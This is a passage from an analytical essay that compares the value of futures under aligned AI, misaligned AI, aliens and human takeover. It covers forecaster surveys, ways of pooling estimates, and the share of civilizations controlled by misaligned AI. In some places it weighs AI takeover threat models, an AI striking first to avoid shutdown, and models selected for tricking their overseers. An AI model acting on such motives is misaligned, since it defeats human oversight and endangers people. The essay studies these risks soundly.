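| Unconscious meh | The same range, with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not a strong dystopia |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares gave odds for four cases. In the first, humanity solves every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what people would ideally want. In the second, humanity somehow never develops advanced AI or greatly enhances its own intelligence. In the third, a random alien species that has aligned its own AI arrives tomorrow and takes over. In the fourth, people deploy a superintelligence not aligned with what they would ideally want.

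Dividing each number by the total for its case turns the odds into percentages. For misaligned AI, the odds are 1:9 between the two "meh" grades, which gives 10% and 90%. For the aliens, they are 1:1:40:20:25:5, starting from strong utopia. These sum to 92, so "pretty good" gets 40/92, or 43%. A dash in the table means more than zero but less than 0.5%.

| Grade | Humans with aligned AI | Humans without superintelligence | Aliens with aligned AI | Misaligned AI |
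|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | About 100% | 3% | 1% | – |
| Weak utopia | – | 15% | 1% | – |
| Pretty good | – | 21% | 43% | – |
| Conscious meh | – | 15% | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious meh | – | 42% | 27% | 90% |
| Weak dystopia | – | 3% | 5% | – |
| Strong dystopia | – | – | – | – |

The second column combines outcomes under humans, aliens and alien-built AI, which makes Soares look more pessimistic about ordinary humans than he is. He assumed that without superintelligence, humanity would have a 50% chance of losing its region to evolved aliens, a 30% chance of losing it to misaligned AI built by aliens, and a 20% chance of keeping it. About 27 of the 42 percentage points on "unconscious meh" come from the alien-built AI, 14 from the aliens and only 1 from humans. If humans kept control, his odds imply an 82% chance of a utopia, usually a weak one.

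Soares called all these numbers rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. He judges value by what humans would favor after careful reflection. He expects this to include welcoming very strange minds, so a future without anything resembling present-day humans could still receive the top grade.

### Why Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI

Soares ranks aliens higher because their values would come from a process more like the one that produced human values. Natural selection favors creatures that leave descendants over many generations, and such creatures probably have compact genomes and live in societies. He suggests that humans came to care about outsiders because personal success depended on more than close family, their minds were too limited to calculate the reproductive benefit of every interaction, and selection had too little time to narrow their concern again. Some aliens may have had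 a similar history. AI developers select for whatever makes a system capable quickly, and Soares thinks the stray goals this produces are much less likely to overlap with human ones. He doubts that rewarding AIs for multiplying would help, because their architecture would still be very different from a living thing's.

Soares also expects consciousness to be rarer in AI than in aliens. He was about 90% confident that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He put the chance that many advanced alien species are sentient at between a quarter and a third, setting aside the possibility that his whole picture of consciousness is mistaken. This explains the 90% on "unconscious meh" for misaligned AI. It also helps explain why aliens have the higher chance of a weak dystopia, since creatures that care about conscious experience can make it terrible as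 well as wonderful. He guessed that the overlap with human values does more good than harm on average, but conceded that this could easily be wrong because humans are the only example.

The ranking can be challenged directly, because AI learns from human data and aliens do not. Two participants debated this in a discussion that began with *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (Barnett, 2023). One thought it very unlikely that AI would be more alien than actual aliens, especially as people will try to align it. The other replied that a successful AI takeover would be strong evidence that those attempts had failed. He imagined an AI that had learned from an immense amount of low-quality web text and whose developers had then, in effect, selected it for tricking its overseers.

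Despite this disagreement, their estimates for misaligned AI were close. The first put misaligned AI at 15% of the value of aligned AI, if either were built immediately. The second put a future controlled by AIs that had taken over at 10–30% of the value of one controlled by humans, and a future controlled by aliens at 50–90%. By both estimates, a takeover would waste most of the future's value, but neither is close to Soares's view that it would waste almost everything.

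### How aligned AI could still lead to a bad future

A reader objected that Soares and Bensinger's first case is good by definition, since it amounts to asking how likely a good outcome is given a machine that creates good outcomes. Another commenter largely agreed but thought the case useful as a baseline, because people may mean different things by "ideally" and "good". The "about 100%" for this case is therefore not an estimate of how often AI that obeys its makers would lead to utopia. The misaligned case, by contrast, is a real prediction, because an AI that narrowly missed what people wanted could in principle still do something close to it.

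Competition might lead to a bad outcome even if AI is well aligned. A third reader imagined that many parties obtain well-aligned AI at about the same time, then use it to pursue short-sighted interests until everyone is ruined. This possibility cut the reader's odds of a good outcome roughly in half. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* is more pessimistic. It considers a gradual transition in which superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice, but governments cannot agree on a global halt or a controlled pace. The essay guesses that most biological humans would then die or die out within about 10 to 80 years, or become digital copies without having clearly agreed to it. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* discusses a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues on a related danger, that people lose influence step by step without a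 sudden takeover. The essay considers this a major problem even in worlds that would have survived the other threats.

The first case also assumes that humanity has one set of ideal wishes. An Effective Altruism Forum commenter on Soares and Bensinger's essay gave up estimating the probabilities because they depend on whose values count. Even if the standard were the average of what everyone alive would want after reflection, the people in charge of the AI might not agree to pursue it.

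If the people in charge are a small group, the outcome is a human takeover, and its value is just as uncertain. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because people fall far short of those standards and developers can choose training data that does not reward cruelty or deceit. The essay also gives reasons why an AI takeover might be worse. It would suggest that alignment had failed, and an AI with very alien values might create nothing worthwhile, which is less likely with a human. But a takeover is also a reason to expect less of the human who carried it out.

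### Who would survive an AI takeover

In Redwood Research's notes on fatalities from AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt writes that if misaligned AI took over, he would expect about half of the people alive now to die, and he puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He counts a forced change of personality as death if it leaves someone a very different person.

He distinguishes three causes. Rapid industrial expansion might destroy the conditions people need to live, for instance by boiling the oceans, and he gives this a 15% chance of causing extinction. An AI might actively want to kill people or transform them beyond recognition, which adds 4%. The takeover itself might require killing, which adds about 5%. Together these make roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is

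25% + (75% × 35%) = 51%

The figure for industrial expansion would be far higher if survival required the AI to care a great deal about people. Greenblatt estimates that sparing them would probably delay the AI by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Keeping them only as digital copies might use a trillionth. He gives an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AI might be impatient, be locked in a race with other AIs, or never get around to such a minor goal. This leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Small motives offer much less protection against killing during the takeover itself.

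One source of such a motive is slight care for people, which Christiano also thought plausible. Greenblatt means a willingness to give up a little for people, not just a weak preference. He argued that even people who mostly judge actions by their total benefits would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. A commenter thought this restraint was natural for humans but a poor fit for AI that learns by pursuing rewards.

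The other reason an AI might spare people is trade. Aliens it eventually meets might offer it something in return for sparing them, and so might distant agents, through acausal trade or evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). Only a tiny fraction of these agents would need to spend a meaningful part of their resources on this, but the AI would have to care about at least one such arrangement. Whether people survive a takeover on Earth could therefore depend partly on how AI transitions end elsewhere, because the potential rescuers are agents who hold power and care about creatures like humans.

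Greenblatt expects the long-run future under AI control to be much worse than one under human control, even if nobody dies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that people with only a tiny share of the available matter and energy could never grow to the level of the AIs in charge, however pleasant their lives were.

### How good a surviving future would be

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) worries in *Better Futures* that humanity will survive but achieve only a small part of the value it could. He separates the probability of "surviving", which means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century through extinction or permanent disempowerment, from "flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity survives. He measures flourishing relative to the best feasible future, one better than 99.99% of the futures humanity might achieve. His own view is roughly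 that the probability of surviving is above 80% and flourishing is below 10%.

If both figures were exactly at those limits, removing all risk to survival would add

20% × 10% = 2%

of the value of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add

80% × 90% = 72%

which is 36 times as much. With 99% survival and 1% flourishing, the ratio would be 9,801. These are comparisons of scale, and MacAskill is not confident that work on flourishing deserves priority, because it may be much harder to make progress on.

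His low figure for flourishing rests on two claims, which he and Fin Moorhouse defend in the same series. The first is that a near-best future is a narrow target, since one serious moral mistake could waste most of the value even in a world that looks wonderful by present standards. The second is that people probably won't agree on what a near-best future is. Trade might make up for this disagreement. If most people want a comfortable human utopia and a minority wants to maximize happiness on a cosmic scale, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want. But trade is less likely to help if only a few people hold power, because it is less likely that any of them has the right values.

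Threats could also destroy much of the value. One group might threaten to create something another group hates unless it receives concessions. If harms weigh 100 times as much as benefits, and people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst possible threats, the future as a whole would be worse than nothing, even if the other 99% were used very well.

MacAskill's 10% and Soares's near-certainty of utopia conflict less than they appear to. Soares assumed that the AI would pursue what humanity would ideally want, while MacAskill averaged over all futures in which humanity survives, including those in which AI faithfully serves people with mistaken values. They would still disagree if Soares expected humanity to come close to achieving what it would ideally want whenever it avoided misaligned AI.

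### If the aim is to reduce suffering

Aligned and misaligned outcomes can look nearly equal in value to someone whose main priority is preventing suffering. Brian Tomasik gives 90% of the weight in his altruistic values to preventing extreme suffering. In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, he puts a 52% probability on human-controlled AI leading to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI, and a 72% probability on human-inspired space colonization causing more suffering than it prevents. He describes most of his figures as quick intuitive guesses, and the 52% doesn't measure how much suffering would differ between the two futures.

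In *My beliefs*, Pablo Stafforini answered a slightly different version of the question, about what he would believe after ten more years of thought. He gave 5%, compared with 65% for Tomasik at the time. Stafforini expects uncontrolled AI to produce no suffering, and a human-controlled future to contain some suffering and far more happiness. Tomasik thinks the processes an uncontrolled AI creates might resemble familiar sentient beings closely enough to count as suffering. Stafforini's 5% doesn't imply that he would prefer uncontrolled AI, because he gives equal weight to happiness and suffering of the same intensity.

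In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Magnus Vinding cites Tomasik's 52% to challenge the common assumption that human control is good and loss of control is bad. He considers it unclear which carries the greater risk of astronomical suffering, and thinks that preventing horrific human-controlled outcomes is about as urgent as preventing horrific AI-controlled ones.

### One split with several sets of values

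Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to aligned AI, 30% to misaligned AI and 10% to a mixed outcome. The table below keeps this split fixed and varies the value of each outcome. In the first four rows, 100 is the best feasible future and 0 is an empty universe, while the last two rows use other measures. The values are illustrative, and none of the people who inspired them proposed these exact numbers. The last column shows the benefit of moving ten percentage points of probability from misaligned to aligned AI.

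| Assumption | Aligned | Misaligned | Mixed | Expected value | Gain from the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI achieves nearly everything, as in Soares's first case | 100 | 0 | 50 | 65 | 10 |
| Competition halves the value of aligned AI | 50 | 0 | 25 | 32.5 | 5 |
| Misaligned AI preserves a fifth of the value, as in the 2023 discussion | 100 | 20 | 60 | 72 | 8 |
| Surviving futures fall far short, as MacAskill expects | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
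| Only the survival of people alive now counts, with Greenblatt's death rate | 100 | 50 | 75 | 82.5 | 5 |
| Only suffering counts, and it is equal everywhere, close to Tomasik's view | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

For the first row, the calculation is

(60% × 100) + (30% × 0) + (10% × 50) = 65

Across the first four rows, the expected value ranges from 7 to 72, even though the forecaster's beliefs about who ends up in control stay the same. The benefit of reducing misalignment varies just as widely. It is zero in the last row, so someone with those values would have no reason to care about the split.

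The mixed outcome affects the total less here because its probability is only 10%. Its value in the first row is 50, on the assumption that half the control preserves half the value. If the parties could trade as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the mixed outcome might be worth nearly 100, which would raise the total to 70. If the mixed outcome consisted of a single AI whose most demanding goals left no room for people, as Yudkowsky suggested, it might be worth 0, which would lower the total to 60.

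The 30% is enough to estimate the misaligned share, since it is the part of the split that covers control by misaligned AI. The value of those outcomes depends partly on whether acausal trade takes place. A commenter on Soares and Bensinger's essay suggested that values with almost nothing in common could be ideal for such trade. Humanity could build its computers in the molecular shape that a distant AI values, and the AI could arrange its own computations to contain joyful conscious life. Each side would give up very little, and the AI's region would go from worthless to valuable by human standards while the AI remained in control.

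MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful about such bargains. They agree that the same resources can sometimes serve two sets of values at once, but think this is unlikely when both sides always want more resources and each has a very specific idea of how to use them.

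## How the numbers change with who is asked and how answers are combined

The calculations above held one forecaster's split fixed. But readers have to choose among many people's estimates or combine them, and either step can change the resulting probability of disaster tenfold.

### Superforecasters and experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, partly to see whether people with opposing views on humanity's long-term dangers could persuade each other. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other risks. From June to October they made forecasts, refined them in teams and wrote out their reasons, with prizes for good explanations. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, gives these medians for AI:

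| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters' figure. For extinction by 2050 it is 37 times as high.

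Doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of this disagreement. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labor, would exist by 2070, and the median AI expert gave 20%. Assuming AGI did exist by then, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. The two groups' estimates therefore differed by a factor of about 1.5 for AGI arriving and 6 for extinction if it did. For extinction by 2200, the figures rose to 3% and 7%, so some of the disagreement is about timing.

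The teams also argued about whether AI could kill everyone. Skeptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others thought an AI might strike first to avoid being shut down, or use up resources that people need to survive. The skeptics' argument applies more to extinction than to takeover, so a superforecaster who gives extinction a 0.38% chance could, without contradiction, give takeover a chance several times as high.

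### Rewards for predicting other people

Forecasters in 2022 could not be paid for being right about 2100. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) recommended testing forecasters partly on how well they predict each other's judgments, because feedback on the real outcomes comes slowly. The tournament used a version of this, called reciprocal scoring, for questions with deadlines after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Those whose predictions about the two groups were closest scored highest.

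Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the others to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to settle on. When teams expect a shared mistake, though, the scoring rewards them for predicting it.

The best reciprocal scorers were less worried than their colleagues. The top fifth of superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.088%. The top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%, less than a tenth of the median for all the AI experts, though the 0.24% figure comes from only five people. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so their scores may reflect familiarity more than insight into the future.

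Four months of discussion hardly moved either side. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. Consistent with the second explanation, the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These believers also overestimated how worried other people were. Fatigue may also have contributed. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and some participants recalled losing motivation over the months.

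### The follow-up on the disagreement

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments were not what had changed their minds.

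Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause of the gap between them. Different expectations about the next few years also explain little of it. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their views on the long-run risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

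Both groups thought AI that outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant mental work would probably exist by 2100 (90% for the skeptics, 88% for the concerned). They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader answered that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on such arguments, because the historical record favors the other side. Another replied that this doesn't make the arguments more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

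The gap was much smaller when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The skeptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%, whereas their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. The longer period makes this question more like an outcome split, which has no deadline. But the question also counted disasters that leave people in control, and it is unclear from the published medians how much of the agreement came from the longer period and how much from the broader definition.

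### People who work on AI risk

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute and several other organizations. Forty-four replied. Both questions concerned the probability that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". The median answer was 20% when the stated cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" and 30% when it was "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The means were about 30% and 40%.

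The second question comes closer than most survey questions to measuring the probability of a misaligned outcome, because it names misalignment as the cause, has no deadline and can include takeovers that people survive. Respondents still interpreted it differently. One answered 56% but would have answered 38% on a literal reading, because the people deploying an AI may want something bad, and its disobedience could then be an improvement. Another answered 50%, but only about 15% after excluding futures that fall short because AI never becomes advanced enough.

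Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like his survey's first question. In the survey, 58% of the respondents he counted in that group did so. Opinions may have shifted in the meantime, but his prediction was too high, an error in the same direction as the one Karger and colleagues observed among worried forecasters.

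Even so, the answers were higher than most estimates that people at the same organizations had published under their own names. One researcher who discussed the results recalled giving listeners who might find high probabilities strange unusually low ones for the arrival of transformative AI. If others do the same, individuals' published breakdowns will tend to understate what they believe.

Familiarity with the arguments is weakly associated with greater concern. Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those contacted. Of these, 21% knew the concept of instrumental convergence fairly well or better (the abstract describes them as having heard of it), and 63% had at most heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which explains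 about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors. Of the experts who knew that concept, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI also have more reason to learn the vocabulary, so the worry may come first. Reading a short passage about AI risk changed opinions only slightly, which is evidence against the idea that a little information would bring skeptical and worried people together. Field found two clusters of belief, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an agent that may escape control. The concerned participants knew somewhat less about practical machine learning, so neither cluster was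 better informed in every area.

### Combining the same answers in different ways

Suppose three people each divide 100% among an aligned, a misaligned and a mixed outcome. For each outcome, the mean is the sum of their answers divided by three, and the median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability into odds (20% becomes 20/80), multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back into a probability.

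| | Aligned | Misaligned | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 46% | 1% | 53% | 100% |
| Ben | 55% | 25% | 20% | 100% |
| Chloe | 1% | 85% | 14% | 100% |
| Mean | 34% | 37% | 29% | 100% |
| Median | 46% | 25% | 20% | 91% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18% | 21% | 26% | 65% |

For the aligned outcome, the last row comes from

(46/54) × (55/45) × (1/99) = 0.0105

The cube root of 0.0105 is 0.219, and 0.219 ÷ 1.219 is 18%.

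A different outcome leads under each method. The misaligned outcome has the highest mean because Chloe's 85% is so large. The aligned outcome has the highest median because the median doesn't depend on how far her answer is from the others. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to answers near zero, so Chloe's 1% sharply lowers the result for the aligned outcome and Ana's 1% does the same for the misaligned one. This leaves the mixed outcome highest, even though only Ana thought it the most likely. Rescaling the last two rows to total 100% would not change which outcome leads in either.

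### When estimates span orders of magnitude

Bates, a health economist, argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) that averages mislead when a forecast multiplies several very uncertain probabilities. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in existential risk. Assuming AGI exists, they gave a probability for each of six steps that must all happen for an out-of-control AI to cause a catastrophe. Averaging the answers to each step and multiplying the averages gave 18.7%. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying them. The geometric mean of the forecasts' odds corresponds to a probability of 1.6%, and about half of the forecasts were below 3%.

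The result is so much lower because one low answer reduces the total more than one high answer can raise it. If six steps each have a probability of 60%, the probability of catastrophe is about 5%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the total to 0.8%, while raising one to 100% increases it only to 8%. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a low-risk world, and that finding out which kind of world we live in matters more than the average.

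Readers objected to the 1.6%. If a coin flip decides whether the chance of extinction is 3% or 33%, the overall chance is the mean, 18%. The geometric mean of odds gives 11%, and anyone who offered bets at that price would lose money on average. The expected values in the previous section require the mean for the same reason. The mean of Bates's artificial forecasts is about 9.7%, six times the headline figure. Bates accepted that the choice of summary figure was debatable but maintained that the spread matters for decisions. In Bates's example, a homeowner learns that the yearly risk of fire is either 1% or 50%, depending on which electrician did the wiring, and the sensible response is to find out which one it was rather than prepare for a medium risk.

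That defense requires the artificial forecasts to represent kinds of world, and it isn't clear that they do. One reader imagined two respondents who both give humanity a 50% chance of survival. The first thinks survival is like a coin toss. The second thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, with a 99% chance of survival in one case and 1% in the other. Bates's method would treat their answers identically, although only the second respondent believes in separate low-risk and high-risk worlds. The spread in the 5,000 forecasts comes from differences between respondents, so it doesn't show how likely alignment is to be easy.

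The headline figure also depends on a few very low answers. It rose to about 7% when Bates removed the most extreme tenth of the answers to each step. Another reader guessed that the choice of respondents matters more than the choice of method, and noted that all 44 people in Bensinger's survey had given more than 1.6%. The figures above mostly support that guess. Different methods applied to Bates's one set of answers gave results from 1.6% to 18.7%, a factor of 12, while the two groups in the institute's follow-up differed by a factor of about 170. But the institute had picked those groups because they disagreed, so the factor of 8 between superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament is a fairer comparison.

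### Whether anyone can check the forecasts

The outcome by 2100 may not show which group in the follow-up was right. The skeptics gave a 99.88% probability to there being no catastrophe by then, and the concerned group gave 80%. If none happens, an observer who had trusted both groups equally should raise their confidence in the skeptics' view from 50% to only 56%. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the concerned group, but there might be no survivors to evaluate the forecasts.

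The institute hoped that accuracy on short-run questions would show whose long-run forecasts deserve more trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasters' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on any long-term risk, as the institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change, but the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's.

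On AI alone, the evidence slightly favors the experts, who were more worried about AI than the superforecasters were. Both groups underestimated progress, but superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems achieved on four benchmarks, while experts gave 24.6%. For example, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. But all four results depend on the speed of progress, so they are close to a single observation, and predicting when AI will win a mathematics medal is a different skill from predicting whether it will pursue its makers' goals. Errors about the date of the AI transition affect an outcome split only if speed changes how the transition ends.

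Future results may better test the two groups' forecasts. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%. The institute also plans to identify the most accurate members of its current AI panel and see what they believe about other topics, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters to produce 75 questions whose answers would significantly change their views on AI risk. They then measured how informative each question would be about extinction by 2100.

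### What can be trusted

A group's typical answer usually stays within an order of magnitude when the question is the same. In 2022 the tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Four years later, different experts on the institute's panel gave 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. The order of the groups has also been stable, with superforecasters lowest and people who work on AI risk highest, though neither kind of consistency shows that any group is right.

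About two-thirds of AI researchers individually considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, so that ranking would probably hold if their answers were combined differently. But the order of the five catastrophe scenarios in the 2020 survey could easily change, because their medians all lay between 10% and 12.5%.

Anyone who needs a single number also has to decide how much to trust each group. Weighting the two sides of the institute's follow-up equally gives about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Giving the skeptics nine times as much weight as the other side lowers that to about 2%. Nobody yet has a long-run track record that would justify one weighting over the other.

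## From the odds for one civilization to a share of all civilizations

Suppose someone has weighed the published estimates, decided whom to trust, and arrived at a 30% credence that misaligned AI will control Earth once its AI transition is over. They could then estimate the misaligned share, the fraction of all civilizations past their AI transition that misaligned AI controls, in three steps:

1. If Earth completes its AI transition, there is a 30% chance that misaligned AI will end up in control.
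2. Earth is a typical case, so the same 30% applies to every other civilization that completes a transition.
3. The expected misaligned share is therefore 30%.

The 30% is an arbitrary figure, and the calculations that start from it are illustrations, not published results.

Few published numbers can be used in the first step without adjustment. For example, someone might give 20% to a war or collapse that prevents the transition, 24% to AI takeover and 56% to everything else. The probability to use is then 24/80, or 30%, because the misaligned share is calculated only among civilizations that complete a transition.

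The third step follows from the other two. If 1,000 civilizations are past their transition and each has a 30% chance of being misaligned, the expected number of misaligned ones is 300. This holds even if their outcomes are connected. For example, if a single event determined all 1,000 outcomes, with a 30% chance that every civilization is misaligned and a 70% chance that none is, the expected number would still be 300.

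The second step requires only that someone who knows nothing specific about other civilizations has no reason to give them different odds from Earth's. The civilizations don't have to resemble one another in biology or politics. Statisticians call such cases exchangeable, which means that swapping any two of them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Under a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1930s, anyone who regards an unlimited series of yes-or-no events as exchangeable can treat them as if some unknown fraction applied to the whole series and, given that fraction, each event were independent of the rest. Here the unknown fraction is the misaligned share, and 30% is the average of the values it might have. A person can therefore expect 30% on average while being nearly certain that the true share is far from 30%.

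### Shared and local uncertainty

If all the uncertainty is local, meaning that each civilization's outcome depends only on its own politics and luck, the share will be close to 30%. With 1,000 civilizations, the share has a 95% chance of falling between about 27% and 33%. With a million, it will almost certainly be within 0.2 percentage points of 30%.

If all the uncertainty is shared, one unknown fact determines the outcome for every civilization. For example, alignment might be achievable either by every species that can build advanced AI or by none of them. The share then has a 70% chance of being 0% and a 30% chance of being 100%.

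Soares made the same distinction in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, where he was 90% confident that fewer than 1% of unrelated superintelligent AIs would be conscious. He thought that almost no misaligned AI is conscious, and most of his doubt was about whether that general view is right, rather than about occasional exceptions. Similarly, he thought the chance that something can break the light-speed limit is greater than one in a billion, but he didn't expect one in a billion thrown baseballs to break it. If the other 10% of his credence were on every AI being conscious, the expected share of conscious AIs would be a little over 10%, even though he was 90% confident that the true share is below 1%.

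Most people's uncertainty about alignment is partly about factors that all civilizations share and partly about factors that vary between them. A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a post about evidential cooperation in large worlds, explains how to handle this mixture. The commenter lists the difficulty of alignment among the shared factors, so averaging over many civilizations doesn't by itself remove the uncertainty. One has to work out the result for each possible value of the shared factors, then average those results, weighted by how likely each value is.

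For instance, suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is fairly easy, in which case 10% of civilizations fail at it, and a one-third chance that it is hard, in which case 70% fail. The expected share is

(2/3 × 10%) + (1/3 × 70%) = 30%

Local luck decides which civilizations fail, but the true share is close to either 10% or 70%, and it is never close to 30%.

Difficulty probably comes in more than two degrees. A Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a fraction, allows any share between 0% and 100%. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). When both parameters are small, more of the probability lies near the two ends. With a = 0.6 and b = 1.4, the mean is 30% and the median is 23%, but there is a 31% chance that the share is below 10% and a 24% chance that it is above half.

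| Uncertainty | Possible shares | Expected share | Expected value of share × (1 − share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All local | About 30% | 30% | 0.21 |
| Beta(0.6, 1.4) | Anything from 0% to 100% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Easy or hard | About 10% or 70% | 30% | 0.13 |
| All shared | 0% or 100% | 30% | 0 |

The last column is the probability that, of two civilizations picked at random, the first is misaligned and the second is not. It matters for trade between misaligned AIs and other civilizations, because such trade requires both kinds to exist. The value equals 0.3 × 0.7 minus the variance of the share, so it falls as the share becomes more uncertain. Treating the share as exactly 30% gives 0.21 in every case, which is 1.5 times the correct value under the Beta distribution. If all the uncertainty is shared, the correct value is 0, because no universe would contain both kinds of civilization.

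Ratios are easier to get wrong. If the share is exactly 30%, the ratio of misaligned civilizations to all others is 0.43. Under the Beta distribution, the average ratio is 1.5, because the ratio becomes very large in the unlikely worlds where nearly every civilization is misaligned. Inverting the ratio doesn't help, because its average is then infinite. A safer method is to estimate the total benefit of an action in each possible world and average the benefits.

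### What Earth's own outcome would reveal

The outcome of Earth's transition is stronger evidence about other civilizations' outcomes when more of the uncertainty is shared among civilizations rather than local to each. It would be no evidence at all if the uncertainty were entirely local, and would settle the other outcomes if the uncertainty were entirely shared.

With a Beta distribution, the calculation is short. A misaligned outcome on Earth adds one to a, and any other outcome adds one to b. The expected share elsewhere then becomes

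misaligned AI takes over Earth: 1.6/3 = 53%

misaligned AI does not take over Earth: 0.6/3 = 20%

In the example where alignment is either easy or hard, the corresponding figures are 57% and 19%. Before the outcome is known, a 30% chance of 53% and a 70% chance of 20% still average to 30%.

The best estimate of the share of other civilizations that end up with misaligned AI therefore depends on who makes it and when. People before their transition would expect 30%. After the transition, an aligned AI would expect 20%, and a misaligned AI that took over would expect 53%. Each AI would think its own kind more common than people had thought beforehand, even though both started from the same beliefs and reasoned correctly.

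### Other branches of Earth's history

Whether a fact is shared or local also depends on which civilizations one compares. The civilizations most similar to Earth's would be other versions of it. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events at the smallest scale split the world into branches, and every possible result happens in some branch. Two versions of Earth that split this morning have the same AI companies, governments and technical methods.

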